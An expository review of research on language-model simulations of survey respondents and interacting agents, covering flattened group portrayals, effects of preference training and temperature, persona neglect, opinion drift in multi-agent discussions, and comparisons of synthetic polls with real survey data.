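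They also tested whether this happens in practice by having four small open models answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of a demographic group. For three of the models, two simulated answers were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to agree as two real ones. The researchers then trained the models further on people's answers, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10 per cent of the human level for all four models on all three surveys. But with very few examples, the answers of the model that had started closest to the human level at first became much too uniform.

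A simulation can have the right amount of disagreement and still get the answers wrong. If 60 per cent of real nurses support the cap and 40 per cent oppose it, a simulation with those figures reversed is just as varied. Pre-training with cross-entropy makes a model match its training text, which may also be narrower than the population. If most articles about non-binary people are about pronouns, a perfectly trained model will also write mostly about pronouns. This narrowness comes from the data, since the loss function doesn't itself push the model towards uniform answers.

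### How 60 to 40 becomes 99 to 1

A low sampling temperature is the simplest way to make minority answers too rare. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them, so a 60 to 40 split becomes 69 to 31. Low temperature cannot explain the flattening that Wang and colleagues found, because they used a temperature of 1 for their main results.

A more likely cause is preference training, the part of post-training in which developers adjust a model towards replies that people, or other models, like better. Each possible reply gets a reward, a number that stands for how well raters would like it. The training raises the average reward but also penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities, and the strength of this penalty is β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* contains a short derivation of the best solution:

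new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

If the reward for "support" is β higher than the reward for "oppose", the 0.6 is multiplied by e (about 2.72) to give 1.63, while the 0.4 stays the same. Rescaled to add up to 100 per cent, the split is 80 to 20. If the advantage is three times β, the split is 97 to 3. If "oppose" has an advantage of β, the majority reverses and only 36 per cent support the cap. If raters like both replies equally well, the split stays at 60 to 40, as a theorem in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) confirms. So preference training makes opinions more uniform only if the reward favours one of them, and makes a majority larger only if it favours the majority.

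There are reasons to expect that training a model on raters' preferences often makes its replies less varied. Skobelev and colleagues cite a finding that raters tend to prefer the reply that a base model considers more likely, even when both are equally correct. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that training can also exaggerate the majority's preference when raters disagree. The usual way of turning raters' choices into rewards makes the difference in reward between two replies equal to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer one of two replies that the model originally considered equally likely. If β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, is 0.1, the trained model gives the preferred reply 99.9999 per cent of the time.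 Developers typically use a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

For the nurses, suppose raters also split 60 to 40 in favour of the "support" reply. With β = 0.1, the odds of "support" grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the result is 99 to 1. Perfect training would reach this split, but real training may stop well short of it. Raters also judge how good a reply is, which is different from voting on a rent cap. The calculation therefore shows how strongly a slight preference can affect a model, but it doesn't establish what GPT-4's developers did to its opinions on housing.

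Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for the loss of variety, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to the pursuit of reward and says the penalty limits it. The formula is compatible with both views. A higher β keeps the model closer to the original split, but it also ties the model more tightly to its earlier behavior. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty into two parts, so that developers can increase variety separately.

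Raising the temperature is a poor substitute. If the nurses could only say "support" or "oppose", a temperature of about 3.5 would turn an 80–20 split back into 60–40. But in a longer answer, the software applies the temperature to every word, and one absurd word makes the next more likely. At 1.4, the same temperature that made GPT-4 produce nonsense, a small model that Slocum and colleagues had trained drifted from a story about a doctor into fragments of computer code. Some developers have removed the temperature setting, including from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026.

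### Comparing models before and after preference training

In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested ten open models on two tasks unrelated to social groups. In one, people had picked the colour they most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", from 88 colour chips. They did this twice for each word, which let the researchers separate differences between people from inconsistency in one person's answers. In the other, people had judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

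Models with preference training were mostly no more varied than their counterparts without it, except for the Gemma family in the colour task when the researchers varied the temperature. No model came close to human variety on colours, and only a few reached it on similarity, all of them without preference training. Adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompt increased variety more than personas or higher temperatures did, but that gives no reason to think the answers vary in the way people's do.

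Preference training thus makes the problem worse, but it isn't the only cause. The models without it also fell short of people, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored gave flat answers too. Results from other comparisons differ on which stage of training removes variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises an experiment in which training on example replies preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in a test of common misconceptions each got answers that all meant the same thing. Many of those questions have one correct answer, though, so some of the agreement is welcome. Skobelev and colleagues cite another comparison, in which some model families lost most of their variety during training on example replies.

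Temperature and preference training also don't obviously explain why some groups come out more homogeneous than others. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each. These were stories, biographies, social media profiles and ten other kinds of text about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. They then compared the embeddings of every pair of texts from the same prompt.

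Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about white Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, and all three differences remained under six other measures of similarity. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04 standard deviations. The racial differences are modest. A random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans roughly 60 per cent of the time. Psychologists have found a similar bias in people, who tend to see socially subordinate groups as more uniform than dominant ones.

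The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice, he" and then praised his compassion. This suggests that the label leads the model to a particular theme, as we would expect from the argument about text on a group. The label "White American" may do this less. Lee and colleagues had no human texts for comparison, but Narayanan Venkit and colleagues later did, and they found that people's accounts of themselves were about equally varied in every group.

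### When the model ignores part of the persona

A sample can also lose its variety because the model makes too little use of the persona. Suppose half of the nurses rent their homes and half own them, and 90 per cent of the renters support a rent cap but only 30 per cent of the owners do, for an overall figure of 60 per cent. If the model's answers don't depend on housing, every persona has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the cap. The overall figure is still right, but renters and owners no longer differ, and the renters are more divided than in reality. If preference training then raises that 60 per cent to 99, almost all renters and owners support the cap.

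Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, looked for this kind of neglect in 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel. They asked eight models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how 1,000 people with one, two or three given attributes would answer each question. They then compared the results with the real answers of every such subgroup with at least 20 members.

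Among real people, the effects of two identities on survey answers roughly add up. If Black respondents were ten points above the average on some question and Republicans six points below it, we would expect Black Republicans to be about four points above it. The researchers used a model's errors to test whether it also combined the two identities. A model makes one characteristic error when the persona is described only as Black and another when it is described only as Republican. If it uses both facts when simulating a Black Republican, its answer should show both errors.

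In 75 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model, one of the errors alone was a better match than the two together. Random noise makes this figure hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers calculated what it would be for GPT-4o mini if the model combined identities perfectly (40 per cent) and if it used only one (84 per cent). The actual figure was 78 per cent. With three attributes, at least 90 per cent of the answers looked as if the persona had only one or two. GPT-5.5's errors were about a third smaller than GPT-4o mini's, but it was no better at combining identities. Telling a model to consider both attributes, or to reason step by step, did not help either.

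How much an attribute mattered had little effect on whether the models kept it. They kept gender 12.5 percentage points more often than its influence on real opinions justified, and race 9.5 points less often. They also kept religion too rarely. GPT-4o mini dropped Black, Hispanic and Asian identities too often and kept white identity too often. The neglect of race and religion was already present in the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and post-training barely changed it, so preference training cannot explain the neglect, at least in that model.

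Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that simulated answers within a given group were more spread out than the real ones, which seems to contradict the earlier findings on flattening. They conclude that flattening affects the differences between groups, not those within them. But they mainly had a model estimate a whole distribution in one reply, while Wang and colleagues collected answers one at a time. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos had models answer as individuals, the answers were less spread out. Leaving out refusals to answer, which the models predicted too often, also cut the extra spread by about half. Whether a simulated group is too uniform or too divided therefore depends partly on how the researcher asks for the answers.

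More detailed personas do not guarantee more variety. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas with 26 attributes each, from age and politics to hobbies and appearance. The models rated the 44 statements of a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 2,058 Americans. They call it "persona collapse" when a model gets many different personas and still produces a narrow population.

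Each set of 44 answers is a point in space. Coverage is the share of real participants who have at least one simulated person nearby. Complexity estimates the number of independent ways in which neighbouring points differ. The last column shows how many of the five ratings are effectively used for an average statement.

| Source of the answers | Coverage | Complexity | Ratings in use |
|---|---|---|---|
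| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

Qwen3-4B's personas come close to most of the participants, but they differ from one another in only half as many ways as the participants do. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model made for role-play, produces personas that look more varied than people but are rarely close to them. CoSER-Llama-8B, trained on literary characters, chose the middle rating 84 per cent of the time. On a set of moral dilemmas, however, it used more of the scale than any other model, so a good result on one questionnaire is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 added little coverage, and the models stayed far below people.

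Each persona was low, neutral or high on every personality trait. The models that followed the personas most faithfully, keeping these levels in the right order, also put the largest gaps between the levels. In Qwen3-32B, the average gap between high and low personas was 13.7 times the typical spread within each level. Since a gap on this scale cannot exceed four points, two personas at the same level typically differed by a fraction of a point. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between ordinary human groups, which are usually less than half the spread within each group. That comparison is a little unfair because groups such as men and women are not selected for being high or low on a trait. But people who all count as extroverts still differ from each other far more than personas at the same level did.

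When the personas introduced themselves in their own words, 89 per cent mentioned their gender, 86 per cent their country and only 23 per cent their social class. Gender thus persists in the simulations in both this study and the one on Pew's data, although it influences Americans' survey answers less than race or religion does. The persona study tested eight models, none of them a leading commercial one. All eight had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show how much of the collapse comes from that stage.

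### Speaking for people who could speak for themselves

Better models might remove some of these faults, but they would not answer Wang and colleagues' moral objection that simulation is the latest case of a long practice of speaking for others. When a researcher asks what it is like to be blind in America, the answer matters because a blind person gives it. In disability research, sighted people in blindfolds have stood in for blind people, although they do not deal with the world as blind people do. Relatives and carers of autistic people have pushed for medical treatment, while autistic people preferred practical accommodation and less stigma. A model that repeats outsiders' views in the first person would make them look like testimony from the group itself.

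Flattening does related harm by repeating the one-dimensional portrayals that groups such as Black people have long faced. A sample in which all women have the same concerns, for example, hides the differences between Black and white women. Persona prompting can also essentialise, which means treating an identity as a fixed nature that explains how someone thinks. In one of the imaginary situations, GPT-4 began replies as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" and as a white man with "Hey buddy".

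Researchers who only want a wide range of reactions can avoid this by using personas that aren't demographic. For the imaginary product tests, Wang and colleagues also tried personas based on star signs, personality types, political leaning and short biographies written by crowdworkers. For every model, at least one of these types matched or exceeded the demographic personas in the number of distinct answers. The biographies usually did best.

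Supporters of simulation also make a moral argument: Hullman and colleagues cite scholars who hope it will provide data on small minorities and other groups that researchers struggle to recruit. A rough simulation might seem better than nothing for a group that nobody would otherwise ask, but the case for it is strongest where there are the fewest people to check it against. A single wave of Pew's panel contains about thirty Black Republicans, and race is what the models most often drop. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) raises the same concern about disability: simulated data reproduce the biases of the populations that the training text covers best. Researchers can meet much of the objection by using simulations only to choose which studies to run with people, provided that members of the group take part in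 those studies and the simulation has not already ruled out the questions they would have raised.

Wang and colleagues accept simulation for some purposes. They object most strongly when the question is about living with an identity, and are less strict about political opinions. They found no misportrayal in simulated annotation, and accept that it may be permissible for datasets too expensive to label by hand. They also make exceptions for pilot studies that add to human data, research that could distress participants, and studies that would otherwise cost too much. The exception for cost is hard to limit, because saving money is the main reason for simulating people.

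## What happens when simulated people talk to each other

When simulated people talk to each other, each message becomes part of the next speaker's prompt, whereas a simulated person's answer to a survey question affects nobody else. A mistake in a conversation can therefore spread through the group, or later messages can outweigh it.

### One round, step by step

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, used a simple version of such a simulation. Ten agents, each with its own persona and memory, discuss a claim, for example that global warming is a conspiracy. Each persona includes a name, age, job, political leaning and starting opinion, from −2 (strongly against the claim) to 2 (strongly in favour). One round has five steps:

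1. The software picks two agents at random, a writer and a reader.
2. The language model receives the writer's persona and memory, and writes a tweet about the claim.
3. The model receives the reader's persona and memory along with the tweet, and writes the reader's reaction.
4. A second model converts the reaction into a number from −2 to 2, which is the reader's new opinion.
5. The software updates both memories, either by adding the new events word for word or by revising a short summary.

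The simulation ran for 100 rounds. GPT-3.5 generated the text for all ten agents, so their errors were likely to be in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what repetition can do to such an error. Suppose an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its persona's starting opinion p, the group's current average g, and the opinion d that the model expresses without any persona:

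new opinion = a·p + b·g + c·d, with a + b + c = 1

Two agents rate the seriousness of a problem at 2 and 8, and the model's own rating is 9. If a = 0.2, b = 0.7 and c = 0.1, the group average rises from 5 to 5.4 in the first round. It then keeps rising to 6.3, because each agent also hears the model's opinion from the other. The agents end up at 5.7 and 6.9, closer to each other and, on average, closer to 9. If they hold on to their personas more firmly, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, they end up at 3.0 and 7.8. If nothing ties them to their personas (a = 0), both end up at 9, however small c is.

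The effect of a one-off error fades. With b = 0.7, a single odd message that shifts the group average loses 97 per cent of its effect after ten rounds. The errors to worry about are therefore those the model repeats in every message.

### Drift towards the model's own opinion

Chuang and colleagues used 15 claims about science, history and common sense that are known to be true or false. The agents' starting opinions were spread evenly over the scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. After the agents discussed false claims, their average opinion was −1.33 and the standard deviation had fallen to 0.60, so most of them had come to reject the claims. After they discussed true claims, the average was 0.52. GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna showed the same pattern.

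Agents that never interacted and only reported their opinion ten times also moved towards the truth, so the drift did not depend on persuasion. Its size did depend on how the claim was worded. Ten agents who began convinced that global warming was a hoax finished at −1.3, in agreement with scientists. Ten who began by strongly rejecting the statement that the planet is warming, which is much the same belief, moved only from −2 to −1.2. Chuang and colleagues suspect that developers train models harder to refute false statements than to endorse true ones.

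Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, found a similar drift on questions that facts alone can't settle. They had GPT-3.5 write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, who then debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third debater had only the persona "You are an American", to show what the model said when it wasn't assigned a party. After each round of replies, the researchers asked every debater to rate how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, and kept the ratings out of the transcript.

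Across 40 debates on each topic, the partisans moved towards the third debater, whose own rating hardly changed. On every topic except immigration, the third debater leaned towards the Democrat's view, so the Republican moved towards the Democrat. Most of the movement came in the first cycle. The partisans also moved in this direction when the third debater was absent.

Pairs of simulated Republicans became more moderate when they debated each other. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with a 2023 English experiment, in which discussing government policy made groups of only Labour or only Conservative supporters more polarised.

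The model's own opinion was usually less extreme than the personas', so a general tendency to moderate would explain much of this equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the model's opinion. They had a Republican agent, run by the open model Mistral 7B, answer 100 political questions 20 times each, and trained the model on the answers. The persona-free debater's final rating of racism fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how much of the model they had trained. In new debates, agents with the same personas as before rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. The training changed more than the model's opinions, because it also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by up to ten points. But a tendency to moderate would not have moved the agents in a Republican direction. Two researchers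 who use the same personas with different models may therefore get different simulated opinions.

These models date from 2023, but *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a similar effect in some newer ones. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical model of opinion change, people balance their initial opinion against what others say, as in the formula above without the term c·d. Their opinions can never leave the range in which they started. With some families of language models, the group stayed within this range, but with others it moved outside, towards an anchor that differed from the agents' starting opinions.

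### Personas that work like orders

Other simulated people hardly change. Michailidis and Santos (*The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, 2026) built a Twitter-like platform at the University of Amsterdam with 500 agents run by GPT-4o mini. They based the agents' personas on answers to a large American election survey. For example, if a participant rated scientists very warmly, the agent was described as loving scientists.

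At each step, an agent saw ten posts, five of them from an algorithm that favoured the opposing party. It could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. If it reposted something, it then read the author's biography and decided whether to follow them. The researchers ran each version of the platform ten times for 5,000 steps. If E is the number of links between the parties and I the number within them, they measured segregation as

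(E − I) / (E + I)

A value of −1 means that nobody follows anyone from the other party. Michailidis and Santos cite a study which found that 20 to 33 per cent of partisans' links on real Twitter cross party lines, which would give values between −0.6 and about −0.34. With full personas, the agents formed almost no links across party lines, although the algorithm kept showing them posts from the other party.

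The researchers then removed three layers of political identity in turn: the lists of people and institutions each agent loved or hated, its party, and its 2020 vote. Removing them from the public biographies made no significant difference. When the researchers also removed them from the agents' instructions, links between the parties became significantly more common once the lists and the party were gone, and more common still without the vote. The agents kept their general ideology and views on which problems mattered most.

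Michailidis and Santos conclude that the model treats statements in a persona as instructions. A real voter who hates Donald Trump may still follow a Republican who posts about football, but a model given that fact in a persona may use it as a rule for choosing whom to follow. Deleting true facts from personas is an odd way to make a simulation realistic, though, because real Democrats know which party they support and still follow some Republicans. The results are also preliminary and come from a single model.

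### Personas that fade

A persona can also fade when nobody argues against it. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. The models then had 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with a neutral partner, who asked simple questions and shared no opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the simulated person filled in a symptom questionnaire, and three of the seven models rated the symptoms visible in the conversation, both on a scale from 0 to 36.

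Between turns 6 and 18, the average questionnaire score changed by no more than 0.2 points for any of these personas. The observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom personas and by 2.4 for the moderate ones, a change that a researcher who checked the personas only by questionnaire would miss. For the high-symptom personas, the ratings fell by 5.5 points with GPT-5.1 but by 1.6 with Claude.

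Five psychologists rated 20 sample texts, and their average scores agreed closely with those of the three models. But each text was a single account of a working day, and the models' scores agreed less with one another as the conversations went on. The study also had no human conversations for comparison, and the symptoms that people with ADHD show may also vary during a chat.

### Less variety in a group

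Simulated individuals already tend to give less varied answers than people do, and talking to each other can reduce the variety that personas add. In *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026), seven models answered 100 open questions from real chatbot users, on subjects such as religion and gender politics. In one set-up, each persona answered alone. In another, it also responded to two neutral follow-up questions, as in an interview. In the third, five personas held a three-round discussion in which they could read everything said so far.

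Yao had a model extract every opinion from the answers, and sorted them into categories by similarity. After adjusting for the number of opinions, detailed biographies produced 46 per cent more categories than no persona when the simulated people answered alone, 82 per cent more in the interviews and only 15 per cent more in the discussions. The average distance between opinions grew by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent in all three set-ups. So in the discussions, personas still spread opinions further apart but added few new kinds of opinion.

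The discussions involved five personas and the other set-ups up to 20, which may explain part of the gap. However, Yao found that going from five to 20 generally made little difference to variety. Telling the agents to agree brought their opinions closer together, but telling them to look for disagreement did not spread their opinions further apart. The discussions still added something, because about half of the categories they produced were missing from the interviews, even after a correction for chance. Real focus groups also converge, so without human discussions for comparison, we can't tell whether 15 per cent is too little.

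### When agents are rigid and when they give way

The debaters gave up their opinions while the Twitter users kept theirs, although both had partisan personas. The tasks may explain the difference. A debater writes a free reply to a growing transcript, much of it by other speakers, on a subject where the model leans one way even without a persona. A Twitter user makes a yes-or-no choice about a stranger and can decide easily from the persona's list of loved and hated groups. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment here varied both the task and the persona, and the studies also used different models.

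Chuang and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they changed only an instruction, and that was enough to make the same personas rigid instead of agreeable. When they told the agents to believe only what supported their beliefs and dismiss everything else, the final standard deviation of their opinions rose from 0.60 to 1.24 for false claims and from 0.66 to 1.52 for true ones. With true claims, the agents were as divided at the end as at the start.

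An agent can also stay consistent in one respect while changing in another. The ADHD personas kept the same questionnaire scores while their conversation became less distinctive. The debaters' ratings did change, perhaps because other speakers contradicted them, or because an opinion is easier to change than a diagnosis.

These experiments suggest some easy checks. Researchers can ask the agents the same questions without letting them talk to each other, add an agent without a persona, and delete sentences from the personas one at a time. If the result barely changes when the agents don't talk, their interaction did not produce it.

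### One author for every part

Some simulations have a single model write the whole dialogue. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) tested how much difference this makes, using 90 social situations in which two characters had private goals, such as selling an antique chair for $100 and buying it for $80. In the Script version, one model received both goals and wrote both parts. In the Agents version, each character had its own model, which received only that character's goal. A third version, Mindreaders, kept the separate models but also gave each one the other character's goal and secrets.

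The researchers ran 450 simulations of each version with GPT-3.5 and another 450 with Mixtral. GPT-4 then rated how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. Scripts and mindreaders scored significantly higher than ordinary agents. In a task where two people had to find a mutual friend, mindreaders did about as well as scripts, so ordinary agents scored lower there because they lacked information. In bargaining, mindreaders did significantly worse than scripts even though they knew the other side's target. The characters in the scripts always reached a deal, whereas separate agents tended to leave when a deal seemed unlikely.

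A script can therefore make negotiation look easier than it is, because its author has already decided how it will end. Human judges also found the scripts more natural than the separate agents' long-winded exchanges, which is another reason not to rely on believability. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the outcomes with human negotiations, so the separate agents' lower scores may not match people's either.

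### The PIMMUR principles

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) turns worries about design into a checklist of six requirements, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The paper applies the checklist to 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The percentages leave out studies that did not report enough to judge.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it (%) |
|---|---|---|
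| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds | 85.4 |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures from the researcher | 92.6 |
| Memory | Agents carry information from round to round | 83.5 |
| Minimal control | Instructions do not steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7 |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7 |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data from people | 36.1 |

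Only 14 studies met all six criteria. Most studies had varied agents that talked to each other and had memory, but in many, the instructions or set-up alone could have produced the result.

To test unawareness, the researchers showed each study's instructions to six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the experiment was about. The models were right in 65.2 per cent of cases, most often with classic games about cooperation and sharing. A model that recognises a famous experiment may reproduce the textbook result. In a pilot, older models were right in 50.8 per cent of cases, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so better models may not fully explain the increase. A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge when playing a participant.

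The figure for minimal control is less certain because the models that judged the instructions disagreed. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 73 per cent of the studies, while GPT-5.6 Terra accepted only 28 per cent. Some models also misclassified ordinary descriptions of personality as steering.

The researchers then reran five published experiments:

- **Fake news:** The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that sentence, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56 to 33 per cent.
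- **Friends and enemies:** According to balance theory, groups of three settle into stable patterns, for example when two friends share an enemy. When agents had a list of everyone's relationships, 61 per cent of groups were balanced. When they had to infer the relationships from conversation, 34 per cent were.
- **Telephone game:** Fifteen agents passed on a message, originally with instructions to be as accurate as possible. Without those instructions, its meaning drifted faster.
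- **Herd effect:** The original agents saw a count of other agents' answers and could change their own. When they heard the answers in a discussion instead, they switched less often. The odds of switching had been about 1.5 times as high in the original.
- **Network growth:** New agents originally chose friends from a list that showed how many friends everyone had. When they chose after conversations instead, a few agents still collected far more friends than the rest.

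According to the paper's summary, reported effects "often vanish or reverse" under the principles, which is a stronger claim than these results support. A third of the agents still believed the fake news, and the pattern of network growth remained. The new version of the friends-and-enemies experiment also made the task harder, so agents may have misjudged who was friends with whom. In the original version, though, agents often cited balance theory in their reasoning, which is direct evidence of awareness.

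None of the reruns included people, so they can't show which version is closer to human behaviour. Real people do have confirmation bias, but agents without the instruction rejected scientific misinformation, such as a claim about hurricanes at the equator, by reasoning from basic geography. Almost every simulation of this kind ended with nobody believing the claim after five rounds, which is hard to imagine on a real social network. A researcher can leave the instruction out and get agents who know too much, or put it in and get a bias that comes from the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* allows the second option if the study asks how biased people would behave, but the researcher then can't report the bias as a discovery.

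### How often researchers compare simulations with people

Decades before language models, researchers built agent-based models, which simulate interacting individuals to study how the group behaves. The agents followed simple numerical rules, and critics often complained that nobody had tested the results against reality. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that used language models for the agents, to see whether testing had improved.

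Twelve of the papers used data from people as a main check, and four more used them as a secondary one. Several compared simulated social media with Twitter or Reddit on how fast and far information spread, which positions users took, or how similar the posts were. One compared simulated alliances and declarations of war with historical records. Another gave its simulated shoppers part of real customers' purchase histories and tested whether they chose the products in the rest. Others repeated economic games with known human results. One comparison showed that early likes and dislikes on a simulated Reddit swayed agents more than they sway people.

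Fifteen papers relied entirely on subjective checks. In some, people judged whether the behaviour was believable or whether they could tell it from human behaviour. In others, the researchers pointed out that the result resembled a well-known social pattern, which is weak evidence if the model's training data described that pattern. Some had a language model judge another model's output or its own. One person classified the papers, so another reader might have counted a few differently. But the much larger PIMMUR audit found a similar share of studies with human data, a little over a third.

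A simulation should be compared with human data on behavior relevant to the question it is meant to answer. Suppose a simulation is meant to show how a new feed algorithm would affect political division. The fact that its posts read like real tweets is little evidence that it captures the algorithm's effect. Larooij and Törnberg would instead check whether the agents share posts, react to what they see and form ties the way real users do.

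## Simulated survey answers and experiments compared with real ones

Surveys make it easy to compare simulated people with real ones, because researchers can ask both the same questions. But researchers still have to choose which figures to compare, and the choice matters because a simulation that caricatures people can look accurate on one figure and be badly wrong on another.

### A close total from two wrong groups

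Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. In reality, 60 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second support a policy, but a simulation returns 75 and 35 per cent.

| | Real support (%) | Simulated support (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Second group | 45 | 35 | −10 |
| Everyone | 52.5 | 55 | +2.5 |
| Gap between the groups | 15 | 40 | +25 |

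The total is off by 2.5 points, less than the margin of error of an ordinary poll of 1,000 people. But anyone reading the group results would think the policy deeply divides the country.

Subgroup error is the difference between the simulated and the real result within one group, here +15 and −10 points. If w is a group's share of the population and e is its error, the error in the total is the sum of w · e over all groups:

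0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−10) = 2.5

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Caricature tends to produce such errors because it pushes groups apart. The gap ratio measures how far:

gap ratio = simulated gap / real gap = 40 / 15 ≈ 2.7

The simulated gap between two groups divided by the real gap is 1 when the simulation is correct. A ratio above 1 means the simulation exaggerates the gap, and a ratio between 0 and 1 means it understates the gap. A negative ratio means the simulation reverses the order of the groups. If the real gap is one point and the simulated gap is five, the ratio is 5, although hardly anyone would care about the difference. Readers therefore also need the gaps in points.

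### Early comparisons

The first large comparison was encouraging. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backstories of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it predict their votes. Its predictions matched their actual votes 90 per cent of the time, according to a summary in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so simulated respondents compete with its product.

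Votes are easy to predict, though, because the backstories could include the person's party and ideology, and most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidates. Predicting that every Republican votes Republican and every Democrat votes Democratic would also score well.

A match rate also favours uniform answers, even when they make the simulated population less realistic. If 60 per cent of nurses support a rent cap, a simulation in which every nurse supports it matches 60 per cent of them. A simulation with the correct 60–40 split, but no further information about individual nurses, matches only 52 per cent, the chance that two independent answers agree.

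Bisbee and colleagues, in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), also examined the spread of answers. They gave GPT-3.5 personas based on 7,530 participants in the same survey and asked how warmly each persona felt towards groups such as Muslims, immigrants and Republicans, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human one, but this is a lenient standard because people's answers to such questions often have a standard deviation of 20 or 30 points. The simulated answers varied much less than people's did. Simulated Democrats also liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats do, and simulated Republicans showed a similar pattern.

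Because of these errors, a researcher who used the simulation to plan a study would have recruited too few people. Based on the simulated data, an estimated 33 partisans would be enough to find out whether hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. The estimate from the human data was almost ten times as high, because real opinions had changed less and varied more.

Bisbee and colleagues also estimated how each personal characteristic related to people's feelings, with the others held constant. In 48 per cent of cases, the simulated relationship differed significantly from the real one, and in about a third of those it ran in the opposite direction. The same prompt also gave different answers in April 2023 and in July, after OpenAI had updated the model.

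### Exaggerated differences between groups

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, tested digital twins as survey respondents. They concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they report that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and gave nearly unanimous answers to some questions.

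Pew isn't neutral either, since its main work is interviewing people. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. But researchers without a polling business have found the same kinds of error. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models about abortion and unauthorised immigration. Accuracy at one level, such as the whole population, did not carry over to smaller groups, and minority opinions appeared too rarely in the models' answers.

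Morris's *Synthetic Sampling Report* (2025), Verasight's first study of the subject, found that overall results were off by an average of 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Within demographic groups, the average error was 8 points. For Black respondents, it reached 15 points on disapproval of Donald Trump, according to a passage quoted on the blog FlowingData. The models almost never answered "don't know", although about 3 per cent of people did. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that neither the newer GPT-5 nor more information in the prompt reliably improved the results.

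Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) provide the most detailed comparison in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. For each question, they gave the profiles of about 100 real participants to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models either chose one answer as each participant or gave a probability for each possible answer.

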